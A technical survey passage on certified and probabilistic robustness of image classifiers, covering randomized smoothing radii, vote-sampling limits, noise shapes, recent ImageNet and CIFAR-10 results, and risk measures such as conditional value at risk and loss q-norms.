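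Later measurements support the same conclusion. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimates how much of a data set must lie within the budget of an error region of a given size. For most settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it finds that this allows much more robustness than the best networks achieve. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) improved the estimate in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. For CIFAR-10 and a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, they found that the geometry of the data would allow an imperfect classifier to be robust on over 93% of images. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the highest accuracy under attack. Prescott, Zhang and Evans didn't build such a classifier, and training one may be much harder than showing that the geometry permits it.

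Eliminating ordinary errors would not guarantee robustness either. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) contrasts results like those of Gilmer and colleagues, which start from a nonzero error rate, with limits that apply even to a classifier that makes no errors on unaltered inputs. If two inputs from different classes are 0.4 apart and an adversary can move each by up to 0.25, it can move both to the midpoint, where any single label is wrong for one of them.

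*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves that the extra error under attack, beyond the best achievable, is comparable to the ordinary extra error plus a term for boundary geometry called boundary susceptibility. The paper leaves open whether that term helps explain why neural networks are so much more sensitive in some directions than in others.

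## Certifying a classifier that votes over noisy copies of its input

Even if a base classifier rarely errs on noisy copies of an image, its nearest error can be arbitrarily close to the clean image. The smoothed classifier returns the base classifier's most frequent label over many noisy copies, and a thin layer of errors contains too few of those copies to change the vote. A low error rate under noise therefore guarantees a distance within which the vote cannot change, and randomized smoothing computes such a distance.

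The method was first used as a defence without a proven guarantee. Cohen et al. credit Lecuyer et al. with the first guarantee and Li et al. with a stronger one. Both gave smaller radii than the votes justify. Cohen et al. then found the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the votes alone.

### From the share of votes to a radius

Let $f$ be the base classifier, and let $\eta$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ in every coordinate. The smoothed classifier returns

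$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big).$$

Suppose the top label at $x$ has probability $p$, and an adversary adds a shift $\delta$ of length $r$ to $x$. Let $X=x+\eta$ be a noisy copy of the original input and $Y=x+\delta+\eta$ a noisy copy of the shifted input. Let $A$ be the region of the input space where the base classifier returns the top label. We know only that $\Pr(X\in A)=p$, and we need to find the smallest possible value of $\Pr(Y\in A)$.

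For any point $z$, let $t$ be its distance from $x$ measured along the direction of the shift. The ratio of the two probability densities at $z$ is

$$\frac{\mu_Y(z)}{\mu_X(z)}=\exp\!\Big(\frac{r\,t}{s^2}-\frac{r^2}{2s^2}\Big).$$

The density ratio rises with $t$ and depends on nothing else about $z$. Among regions with probability $p$ under $X$, the half-space $H$ of all points with $t\le s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ therefore loses the most probability under the shift. Any other such region replaces part of $H$ with a part of the space outside $H$ that is equally probable under $X$. The density ratio is higher outside $H$ than inside it, so this exchange can only raise the probability under $Y$. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing.

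Under $Y$, the coordinate $t$ is Gaussian with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$, so the half-space keeps a probability of $\Phi\big((s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)-r)/s\big)$. For every base classifier, then,

$$\Pr\big(f(x+\delta+\eta)=\text{top label}\big)\ \ge\ \Phi\!\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac rs\Big).$$

The right-hand side exceeds one half as long as $r<s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Within that radius the top label still has a majority, so the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same. With $p=0.99$ and $s=0.5$, the radius is $0.5\times2.326$, or about 1.16.

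The formula for the radius doesn't include the number of dimensions, because only movement along the shift matters. The radius is also the distance at which a flat boundary would produce the same error rate under noise. Of all base classifiers with the same $p$, one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift is the easiest to defeat, and the certificate allows for that case. For a linear classifier with two classes, the certificate is exact. For example, the input (1, 1) is at distance 1 from the boundary of the classifier with score $3x_1+4x_2-2$. With $s=0.5$, the top label gets $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%, of the votes, and the formula gives a radius of $0.5\times2=1$.

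For other base classifiers the certificate can be very conservative. In one version of an example by Cohen and colleagues, inputs lie on a line, the base classifier errs only between −0.613 and 0.613, and the noise has standard deviation 1. At zero, the base classifier gets 46% of noisy copies wrong. That share is smaller at every other point, so the vote is right everywhere. Yet the certified radius at zero is only 0.1, because a classifier with a flat boundary 0.1 away would also get 54% of the copies right.

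Knowing the runner-up's share as well can enlarge the radius. The same argument shows that a shift of length $r$ raises a label of probability $p_B$ to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+r/s)$, so the top label stays ahead within

$$R=\frac s2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

If the top label has 60% of the votes, no other label has more than 10% and $s=0.5$, this radius is 0.38. The simpler formula gives 0.13 because it counts all of the remaining 40% as votes for one other label. Cohen and colleagues use the simpler formula because in their networks the remaining votes mostly went to a single runner-up.

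The shift bound holds for any event under Gaussian noise, so it also applies to outputs other than labels. Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, apply it to systems that predict a vehicle's path. Averaging predictions over noisy copies can blend "turn now" and "wait" into a path no driver would take. They instead group the predictions into clusters, average within each cluster, and bound how much each cluster's probability can change under a shift.

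### What stays fixed inside the radius

The certificate guarantees that the winning class stays the same, but the votes themselves can change a lot. For $p=0.99$ and $s=0.5$, the bound allows the following.

| Length of the adversary's shift | Largest possible share of wrong noisy copies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 9.2% |
| 1.0 | 37% |
| 1.16 | 50% |

These shares are upper bounds on the smoothed loss of the base classifier. That loss stays below one half inside the radius, so the worst-case loss of the *smoothed* classifier is zero there. Labelling a single noisy copy saves time but gives a weaker guarantee, that the error rate is at most 9.2% at a shift of 0.5. Running the base classifier on the image without noise gives no guarantee, because the label of a single point does not affect the average over the noise.

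A deployed system also only approximates the smoothed classifier, because nobody can compute $\Pr(f(x+\eta)=c)$ exactly for a neural network. It takes a finite sample of votes, which may be too close to identify a winner. Cohen and colleagues point out that an adversary can exploit this by using a shift slightly shorter than the certified radius to make the vote nearly even.

Suppose the system draws 100 noisy copies and allows at most a 0.1% chance of returning a label other than the smoothed classifier's. If only two labels receive votes, the system answers only when one gets at least 67. For a base classifier with a flat boundary, a shift of 1.10 cuts the top label's expected share from 99% to 55%, and the system then declines to answer about 99% of the time. The certificate for radius 1.16 still holds because the smoothed classifier's label hasn't changed. If declining to answer is itself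 harmful, the operator should certify that the top label keeps a margin above 50%. In this example, an expected share of at least 60% is guaranteed only for shifts up to 1.04.

### The certification algorithm

The algorithm of Cohen and colleagues replaces the unknown $p$ with a lower confidence bound.

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of the input, run the base classifier on each, and take the most frequent label as a guess.
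2. Draw 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get the guessed label.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound $\underline p$ on that label's probability, with an error level of $\alpha=0.001$.
4. If $\underline p$ is above one half, return the label and the radius $s\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline p)$. Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because the guess depends on the first. A label that wins a small batch by luck has an inflated count in that batch, and reusing the count would bias the bound. A wrong guess usually just makes the algorithm abstain, because that label's count in the fresh batch falls below half.

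With 99,000 votes out of 100,000 and $s=0.5$, the lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius about 1.145, slightly below the 1.163 it would be if the probability were known to be 0.99. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the bound drops to 0.976 and the radius to 0.99.

A separate procedure handles everyday predictions and needs far fewer draws. It compares the counts of the two leading labels and abstains unless a binomial test rules out a tie. On ImageNet with $s=0.25$ and 100 draws, it took 0.15 seconds per image, gave the right label on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 draws, it was right on 69% and abstained on 1%. Certifying an ImageNet image with 100,000 draws took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware.

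### Limits that come from counting votes

Even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt about $p$. If all $N$ copies get the same label, the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/N}$, and the certified radius cannot exceed $s\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/N})$. For 100,000 votes and $\alpha=0.001$, this ceiling is about $3.8s$. It applies even to a base classifier that returns the same label for every input, whose true radius is infinite. The number of votes needed to raise the ceiling soon becomes impractical.

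| Certified radius | Unanimous votes needed at $\alpha=0.001$ |
|---|---|
| $3s$ | 5,100 |
| $4s$ | 218,000 |
| $5s$ | 24 million |
| $6s$ | 7 billion |

(Cohen and colleagues round the figure for $4s$ to $10^5$.) The ceiling also reveals a mistake in their paper. The main results table lists 19% certified accuracy at radius 2.0 for a classifier with $s=0.5$ and 57% standard accuracy. With 100,000 votes, that classifier cannot certify any radius above 1.9. The appendix lists the 19% under $s=1$, where standard accuracy is only 44%.

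Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more noise, which hides more of the image's content. On ImageNet, raising the noise level $s$ from 0.5 to 1 lowers certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 46% to 38%.

If someone certifies 10,000 inputs at $\alpha=0.001$, as many as 10 of the certificates may be false on average. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for the headline figure. Suppose the algorithm certifies a share $c$ of $m$ test inputs with the correct label. Then with probability at least $1-\rho$, the true certified accuracy is at least

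$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(c-\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\ln(1/\rho)}{m}}-\frac{\ln(1/\rho)}{3m}\right).$$

With $\rho=0.001$, this correction lowers the 49% on 500 ImageNet images to 48.0%. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the correction is about 0.2 percentage points.

The correction covers only the total. To have 99.9% confidence in all 10,000 certificates at once, the operator needs an $\alpha$ of one in ten million for each. This lowers the ceiling on the certified radius for a unanimous vote of 100,000 only from $3.8s$ to $3.6s$.

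### Other norms and the number of dimensions

Gaussian noise protects against shifts of limited Euclidean length. In $n$ dimensions, a Euclidean radius of $r$ guarantees a maximum-norm radius of $r/\sqrt n$. On CIFAR-10, where $n = 3072$, a Euclidean radius of 1.16 therefore covers maximum-norm changes of only up to $1.16/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 5/255. On ImageNet, the same radius covers changes of under 1/255.

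Cohen and colleagues prove that for every shift longer than $R$, some base classifier has the same vote shares at the original input but a smoothed prediction that changes under that shift. The largest region that can be certified from the vote shares alone is therefore a Euclidean ball of radius $R$.

Noise of another shape gives a region of another shape. Suppose each coordinate gets independent uniform noise between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. Shifting the input by $\delta_i$ in one coordinate moves a share $|\delta_i|/(2\lambda)$ of the noise out of its old range, and over several coordinates the losses at most add up. The top label's probability therefore falls by at most $\sum_i|\delta_i|/(2\lambda)$, and it keeps its majority while

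$$\sum_i|\delta_i|<2\lambda\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

The $\ell_1$ norm of a perturbation is the sum of its absolute changes. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) used uniform noise to certify 39% of ImageNet images at an $\ell_1$ radius of 4, with training that encourages the same output on clean and noisy images. This radius allows changes totalling 1,020 brightness levels, however the adversary spreads them. Earlier work with Laplace noise had reached 14%.

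No choice of noise does the same for the maximum norm. Yang and colleagues prove that in high dimensions, smoothing cannot certify useful accuracy at an $\ell_q$ radius beyond a constant times

$$\min\big(1,\ n^{1/q-1/2}\big).$$

For the maximum norm, where $q$ is infinite, this is $1/\sqrt n$, the same rate at which the Gaussian conversion shrinks, so better noise could improve the constant but not the rate. Yang and colleagues compare their theorem with two results from the same year. Blum and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, noise suited to norms with $q>2$ must be large in each coordinate, which is indirect evidence of the same difficulty. Kumar and colleagues ruled out certain families of noise for the maximum norm. Yang and colleagues' theorem covers every noise distribution, including schemes that choose a different distribution for each input.

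The theorem assumes that the certificate uses only the probabilities of the labels under noise. Such a certificate has to hold for the most fragile classifier with those probabilities, even if the network being certified is more robust. Deterministic proofs also use the network's weights, so the theorem doesn't limit them.

The factor $\sqrt n$ also matters less when extra pixels add no new content. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger images stay recognizable under stronger noise. When a picture is enlarged from 56 by 56 pixels to 224 by 224, each original pixel becomes a block of 16, and averaging over the block divides the noise by four. The larger picture therefore tolerates four times as much noise, and its Euclidean radius is four times as large. Since $\sqrt n$ also grows by a factor of four, the radius in the maximum norm stays the same.

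### Recent accuracies, and noise levels chosen for each input

The theorem holds for any base classifier, so engineers can improve the votes by using a denoiser followed by an ordinary network as the base classifier. The denoiser is a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise from images, and it cleans each noisy copy before the ordinary network labels it. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured such systems on ImageNet with 10,000 votes per image. The 2019 column gives the best result of Cohen and colleagues at each radius.

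| Euclidean radius | 2019, best noise level | Denoiser, $s=0.5$ | Denoiser, $s=1$ | Multiscale | Dual smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 74.4% | 56.0% | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.4% | 47.8% | 55.8% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 52.4% | 37.4% | 41.0% | 48.0% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 34.8% | 29.4% | 30.8% | 33.6% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 0% | 24.0% | 25.2% | 17.0% |

At radius 1, the 52.4% is more than twice the 22.4% that LipNeXt certifies deterministically. On CIFAR-10 in the maximum norm, the deterministic method does better: SortNet certifies 40.4% of images at a budget of 8/255. That budget corresponds to a Euclidean radius of 1.74, and dual smoothing certifies 8.8% at radius 1.75.

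Of the two fixed noise levels in the table, $s=0.5$ does better up to a radius of 1.5 but certifies nothing at 2.0, because at this noise level even 10,000 unanimous votes can't certify a radius above 1.6. Some images remain recognizable under heavy noise and others don't, so it makes sense to choose the noise level separately for each image.

However, an adversary's shift could then change the noise level too. The shift bound doesn't cover this, because it compares two Gaussian distributions with the same $s$. Sun and colleagues solve this by certifying the choice of noise level as well. A first smoothed classifier votes on which of a few noise levels to use, and the standard algorithm gives a radius within which that choice cannot change. A second smoothed classifier then labels the image at the chosen level and gets its own radius. The smaller of the two radii is valid for the whole system.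 If each certificate has an error level of $\alpha/2$, the chance that either one fails is at most $\alpha$. They also checked their proofs by computer in the proof language Lean.

For example, if the noise level is certified for shifts up to 0.8 and the label for shifts up to 1.2, the whole system is certified only up to 0.8. A larger shift might make the system use a different noise level, at which another label wins.

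The extra vote raises the time per CIFAR-10 image from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 9% to 17% over Multiscale, an earlier method that also adapts the noise, at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. But a fixed noise level of $s=0.5$ still beats dual smoothing by 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points at every radius up to 1.5. The pattern is the same on CIFAR-10, where fixed noise of 0.5 certifies 49.5% of images at radius 0.5 and dual smoothing certifies 45.3%. An operator who knows the radius in advance does better with one noise level tuned for it. Dual smoothing is useful when a single system has to certify inputs over a wide range of radii.

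### Noise that differs by direction

Other methods vary the noise between pixels, with less of it where the image carries the information. If coordinate $i$ gets noise with standard deviation $s_i$, dividing every coordinate by its own $s_i$ brings back the standard case. The label then stays fixed for every shift with

$$\sqrt{\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^2}{s_i^2}}<\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

This region is an ellipsoid. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) extends the rescaling to other noise distributions and norms, and measures the region's size in two ways. One is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside, which depends on the smallest $s_i$. The other is based on volume and uses the geometric mean of the $s_i$.

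The volume measure can be much larger than the certified Euclidean radius. With two coordinates, noise levels of 0.25 and 1, and $p=0.99$, the ellipse extends 0.58 in one direction and 2.33 in the other. Its volume measure is 1.16, the same as for uniform noise of 0.5, but the guarantee doesn't cover a shift just over 0.58 in the less noisy direction. An operator who faces an adversary limited by Euclidean distance should therefore ignore the volume measure.

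Hong and colleagues report high accuracies, such as 77% on CIFAR-10 at radius 1, measured as a true ball. They use a variant in which a neural network computes a noise level and a fixed offset for every pixel from the input. The proof assumes that these noise levels and offsets stay as computed from the clean input, whatever shift the adversary applies. But a deployed system under attack receives only the shifted input, and the paper's prediction algorithm recomputes them from that input.

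In an extreme case, the generating network could guess a label and return an offset that turns the input into a standard picture of that label. Every noisy copy would then get the same vote, and the certificate would reach the sampling ceiling for every image, but any small shift that changed the guess would also change the final answer. Hong and colleagues note that their generator does produce large offsets. Their argument that the method is sound depends on keeping the clean input's maps for all shifted inputs. Sun and colleagues certify that their noise level stays constant, but Hong and colleagues don't certify this for their generator's output. The 77% figure therefore doesn't describe a system that an adversary can query.

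The same paper tests noise maps that are fixed in advance, either by a simple pattern or by training on the whole data set. The certificate is sound for these maps. They increase the radius only modestly, and the simple patterns lower certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Most of their benefit appears in the volume measure.

### Cheaper votes and discarded votes

Most of the computation for a certificate goes into running the base classifier on 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies. One way to reduce it is to stop early, but the Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't allow this. Voracek (2024) makes early stopping valid with a confidence sequence, a bound that holds at every draw simultaneously, so the tester can check the votes as they come in and stop when the answer is clear. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with the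 standard algorithm at $s=0.5$. The time per image fell from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet, while certified accuracy at each radius stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the standard algorithm's.

Lin and colleagues' own method replaces the votes with a calculation. It runs the network once, approximates it by a linear function around the input, and uses this to derive an approximate distribution of the label probabilities under noise. It then draws its 100,000 samples from that distribution, which takes almost no compute, and puts the count into the usual formula. A certificate takes 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10, and on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, the method is up to 494 times as fast as ordinary smoothing.

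However, the confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real votes. The paper's own comparison suggests that this difference is very large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noisy images, ordinary smoothing with 100,000 real votes confirms a majority for the correct label on 8.4% of images, while the approximate method reports one on 85.4%. So on at least 77% of images, the approximate method certifies a majority that direct counting didn't find. On ImageNet, the figures are 0.4% for ordinary smoothing and 67.0% for the approximate method.

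The likely cause is the linear approximation, which is accurate only for small changes. Noise with $s=0.5$ moves a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of about 28. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on a later step of the approximation, also for small variances, but it doesn't cover the error of the linear step. Their figures are therefore only estimates of robustness, and they are poor estimates for these networks.

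*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the usual formula can certify too large a radius when a system discards some noisy copies before the vote, such as those where the base classifier isn't confident. For example, suppose the inputs lie on a line, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the system keeps only copies below −1, which get label 0, and copies above 1, which get label 1. At the input −0.1, label 0 wins 57.6% of the remaining votes, and the formula returns a radius of 0.19. But by symmetry the vote is tied at zero, so moving the input just over 0.1 to the right changes the answer.

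The theorem controls the probability that a noisy copy falls in a fixed region. It doesn't apply to a label's share of the surviving copies, because the number of survivors also changes as the input moves. The tester repairs the certificate by keeping the discarded copies in the total. In the example, a noisy copy survives and gets label 0 with probability 0.184, and survives and gets label 1 with probability 0.136. The formula for two labels then gives a radius of exactly 0.1.

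The correction can be large. Suppose a filter discards nine copies out of ten and one label gets 90% of the rest. With $s=0.5$, the naive radius is 0.64. Among all copies, however, the label's probability is only 0.09, against 0.01 for all other labels combined, so the corrected radius is 0.25. Khilji and colleagues prove that the naive formula is safe if the retained copies form a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Confidence filters generally don't retain a convex region, and in one published filter they found label changes inside the naive radius. Counting the discarded copies requires no extra runs of the network, since the system has already drawn them.

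## Requiring correctness on most perturbations

A classifier can have a low average error rate and still misclassify some inputs under every perturbation, while a worst-case guarantee fails for an input if even one allowed perturbation causes an error. Two requirements fall between these. One limits each input's error rate under noise to a small value. The other averages the loss over noise, giving extra weight to high losses.

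### A tolerance for each input

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* sets a tolerance $\rho$. With $m(x)$ for the noise error rate at $x$ under the distribution $P$, the loss is

$$T_\rho(x)=\mathbf 1\big[m(x)>\rho\big],$$

and its average over inputs is the share of inputs that fail. At $\rho=0.01$, the ordinary ResNet-18 that Zhang and colleagues tested passes on 89.82% of the images it classifies correctly.

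Neural networks train on a continuous loss, which grows as the network gives the true label less probability. For such a loss, the matching quantity is the quantile loss, the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$:

$$Q_\rho(x)=\min\big\{u:\ \Pr\big(\ell(f(x+\eta),y)>u\big)\le\rho\big\}.$$

For the 0-1 loss, this is the same as $T_\rho(x)$. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is instead the mean loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of draws.

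Suppose ten equally likely perturbations of an image give losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 1.8 and 6.0. The mean loss is 1.0.

| Tolerance $\rho$ | Quantile loss | Conditional value at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.82 |

If the largest loss rose from 6 to 60, the quantile loss at $\rho=0.2$ would stay at 0.6, but the conditional value at risk would rise from 3.9 to 30.9. The quantile loss therefore gives training no reason to reduce the worst losses. It is also hard to minimize, so *Probabilistically Robust Learning* trains on the conditional value at risk, which is never smaller and has a convenient formula:

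$$C_\rho(x)=\min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb E\,\max\big(0,\ \ell(f(x+\eta),y)-\alpha\big)\Big\}.$$

In the example, with $\rho=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.6$, two losses exceed $\alpha$, by 1.2 and 5.4. The mean excess over all ten draws is therefore 0.66, which gives $0.6+0.66/0.2=3.9$. Finding the best $\alpha$ for an image takes a few gradient steps on a single number.

With $\rho=1$, the conditional value at risk is the mean loss. The paper also states that the quantile loss at $\rho=1/2$ equals the mean if the noise is symmetric, but this requires the mean and median of the *losses* to be equal, which symmetric noise doesn't guarantee. In the example, the mean loss is 1.0 and the median loss is 0.3.

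The paper writes the mean over the worst 5% of draws as conditional value at risk at level 0.95, while *It begins with a boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) writes it at level 0.05. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which convention each one uses.

Bungert and colleagues show that, for the 0-1 loss, the conditional value at risk is $\min(m(x)/\rho,\,1)$, where $m(x)$ is the error rate on perturbations of $x$ and $\rho$ is the tolerance. At $\rho=0.01$, an input with an error rate of 0.5% therefore adds 0.5 to the total, even though it is within the tolerance. If the conditional value at risk averages 0.1 over all inputs, at most 10% of them exceed the tolerance.

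### Errors with probability zero

Setting $\rho=0$ gives the essential supremum of the loss, which is the smallest value that the loss exceeds with probability zero. This can be lower than the worst-case loss. Suppose a classifier on the line errs only at 0.3, and noise drawn uniformly from [−0.5, 0.5] is added to the input 0. The noise hits 0.3 with probability zero, so the input passes at every tolerance, including $\rho=0$, even though its worst-case loss is 1.

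Digital images still have this problem in practice, even though they take only finitely many values. If each of 3,072 colour values can move by up to 8 levels either way, there are $17^{3072}$ perturbed images, or about $10^{3780}$. Under uniform noise each has a positive probability, but a single wrong image violates the requirement only if $\rho$ is below about $10^{-3780}$, and no sampling test can establish an error rate that low.

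A classifier can meet the requirement even if it misclassifies the original input. For example, if it errs only between −0.001 and 0.001, its noise error rate at $x=0$ is 0.002, so it passes at $\rho=0.01$. Bungert and colleagues looked for such cases in a CIFAR-10 network trained with this method. For most misclassified images, the network also misclassified all 100 noisy copies, but for some it classified most copies correctly.

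Their remedy is to use the larger of the loss on the original input and the loss under noise. A tester can apply the same rule by counting an input as passed only if the classifier is also right on the original input. The remedy doesn't cover isolated errors elsewhere, such as the one at 0.3.

Bungert and colleagues also prove that the lowest achievable average of $C_\rho$ tends to the lowest achievable average worst-case loss as $\rho$ goes to zero, provided the noise is suitable and the classifier can take any form. This result is only about the best achievable values, so it doesn't imply that a given classifier that does well at a tiny $\rho$ also does well in the worst case.

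### Giving high losses more weight

Rice and colleagues use no threshold. They take the $q$-norm of the loss over the perturbation distribution:

$$N_q(x)=\Big(\mathbb E_{\eta\sim P}\ \ell\big(f(x+\eta),y\big)^q\Big)^{1/q}.$$

At $q=1$ this norm is the mean loss. As $q$ grows, the largest losses dominate, and the norm tends to the maximum if the loss is continuous and the noise can reach every part of the perturbation set. (This $q$ is unrelated to the norm that measures the size of a perturbation.) For the ten losses above, the norm is 1.0 at $q=1$, 2.0 at $q=2$, 4.8 at $q=10$ and 5.9 at $q=100$, compared with a maximum of 6.0.

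For the 0-1 loss the norm is $m(x)^{1/q}$, so at a single input it carries the same information as the noise error rate $m(x)$. An error rate of one in a million becomes 0.25 at $q=10$ and 0.986 at $q=1000$. When averaged over inputs, the norm gives more weight to errors that are spread over many inputs. For example, the average error rate is 0.01 whether every input fails on 1% of draws or 1% of inputs always fail, but the average 2-norm is 0.1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

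Estimating the norm for large $q$ is difficult. The obvious method is to draw perturbations at random, average the $q$-th powers of their losses and take the $q$-th root. If the loss is 10 on one perturbation in a million and 0.1 on all others, the true norm at $q=100$ is 8.7. But 500 random draws will almost certainly all have a loss of 0.1, giving an estimate of 0.1.

Path sampling avoids this by drawing more and more often from the high-loss perturbations. Let $p_t$ be the noise distribution reweighted in proportion to the loss raised to the power $t$. At $t=0$ this is the original noise, and at larger $t$ it concentrates where the loss is high. Write $z(t)$ for the mean of $\ell^t$ under the original noise. The derivative of $\log z(t)$ is the mean of $\log\ell$ under $p_t$, and $z(0)=1$, so integrating from 0 to $q$ gives

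$$\log N_q(x)=\frac1q\int_0^q \mathbb E_{\eta\sim p_t}\log\ell\big(f(x+\eta),y\big)\,dt.$$

The estimator therefore raises $t$ from 0 to $q$ in equal steps, draws one perturbation from $p_t$ at each step, and returns the geometric mean of the losses. In the example, the reweighted odds of a bad perturbation are $10^{-6}\times100^t$, which reach 1 at $t=3$. So about 3% of the samples between $t=0$ and $t=100$ have a loss of 0.1, and 97% have a loss of 10. Their geometric mean is $10^{-0.03+0.97}$, or 8.7, which is the correct value.

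The sampler still has to find the high-loss perturbations. Rice and colleagues use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the perturbation as a moving particle.

1. Start from the previous perturbation and give it a random momentum.
2. Move it in several small steps, while the gradient of the log loss, multiplied by $t$, pushes it towards higher losses.
3. If a coordinate leaves the perturbation set, reflect it back and reverse its momentum.
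4. Accept or reject the end point at random, with a probability that keeps the samples distributed as $p_t$.

The gradient has almost no influence on early samples and a growing influence on later ones. For perturbations without a usable gradient, such as their mix of rotations, flips and crops, they propose random steps instead.

### The CIFAR-10 measurements of 2021

Rice and colleagues compared three networks under uniform noise within 0.03 (just under 8/255) of each image in the maximum norm. Plain sampling used 500 draws per image. Path sampling used 50 samples with 10 steps each, and the attack used 50 gradient steps from each of 10 starting points. The table gives the average loss over images.

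| Training | $q=1$ | $q=10$ | $q=100$ | $q=1000$ | $q=1000$, plain sampling | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 1.216 | 18.142 |
| With random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 0.756 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 0.761 | 1.411 |

(The first four columns of losses come from path sampling.)

The ranking of the networks depends on $q$. The network trained with noise has the lowest loss at $q=1$ and $q=10$. The adversarially trained network has the highest loss at $q=1$ but the lowest at $q=100$ and above. The first and last columns alone show that the ranking reverses, but not the $q$ at which this happens.

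The plain estimate of 1.216 nearly equals the largest loss among the random draws. With 500 draws at $q=1000$, the largest loss is at most $500^{1/1000}$ times the estimate, or about 0.6% higher. So the largest loss among 500 random perturbations of each image averaged about 1.2, while the attack found losses averaging 18.

Rice and colleagues treat the higher of two estimates as the more accurate. That is reasonable for the plain method, whose average result is never above the true norm, but path sampling with only 50 samples can overestimate or underestimate it.

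The gap between 4.991 and 18.142 doesn't measure that error, because even the exact norm at $q=1000$ may be far below the maximum. Suppose the highest losses fill a box half as wide as the perturbation set in each of the 3,072 coordinates. The box holds a fraction $2^{-3072}$ of the perturbations, and the thousandth root of that fraction is about 0.12, so a loss of 18 throughout the box would contribute only about 2.1 to the norm.

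### Why neither is a smoothed guarantee

In both requirements, the noise is centred on the original input. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2022) describes the opponent in the tolerance requirement as a lazy adversary, who samples a perturbation instead of searching for one. A smoothed guarantee covers an adversary who chooses the worst shift before noise is added. The results below are for the three classifiers on the line from the first section, with the same noise and budget.

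| Where the classifier errs | Noise error rate | Tolerance loss, $\rho=0.01$ | 10-norm | Smoothed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only on [0.300, 0.301] | 0.001 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| from 0.4 upward | 0.1 | 1 | 0.79 | 1 |
| from 0.55 upward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

At $\rho=0.1$ the second classifier would pass, although an adversary who moves first makes it err every time. The third passes at every tolerance and has a norm of zero for every $q$, but the same adversary makes it err a quarter of the time.

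For Gaussian noise, the shift bound from randomized smoothing converts an error rate at one input into a limit on the error rate at a shifted input. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, guaranteeing at most 1% errors after a shift of 0.5 requires an error rate of at most 0.044% at the original input.

If the noise is uniform over a box, the error rate at the original input gives almost no information about the error rate after a small change to every pixel. Moving the box by 1% of its width in all 3,072 coordinates leaves an overlap of only $0.99^{3072}$ of its volume, about 4 parts in $10^{14}$.

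### Choosing the tolerance or the power

The tolerance is a probability, so an operator can derive it from the failure rate allowed for the whole system. Zhao points to standards such as IEC 61508, which set acceptable rates according to how critical a system is. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through an aircraft braking system in which a neural network detects no-entry signs. Under the safety assessment, the network's misses may cause a failure on 4 flights in 10,000. Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000, assuming that an average flight passes two signs.

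The system examines 12 images of each sign. Suppose it confirms a sign when the network detects it in at least six. The network can then miss the sign in 12% of images and still meet the safety target if errors are independent, but in only 0.02% if the images always fail together. The acceptable miss rate per image therefore depends far more on how errors cluster than on the safety target, and errors on consecutive images of one sign are unlikely to be independent.

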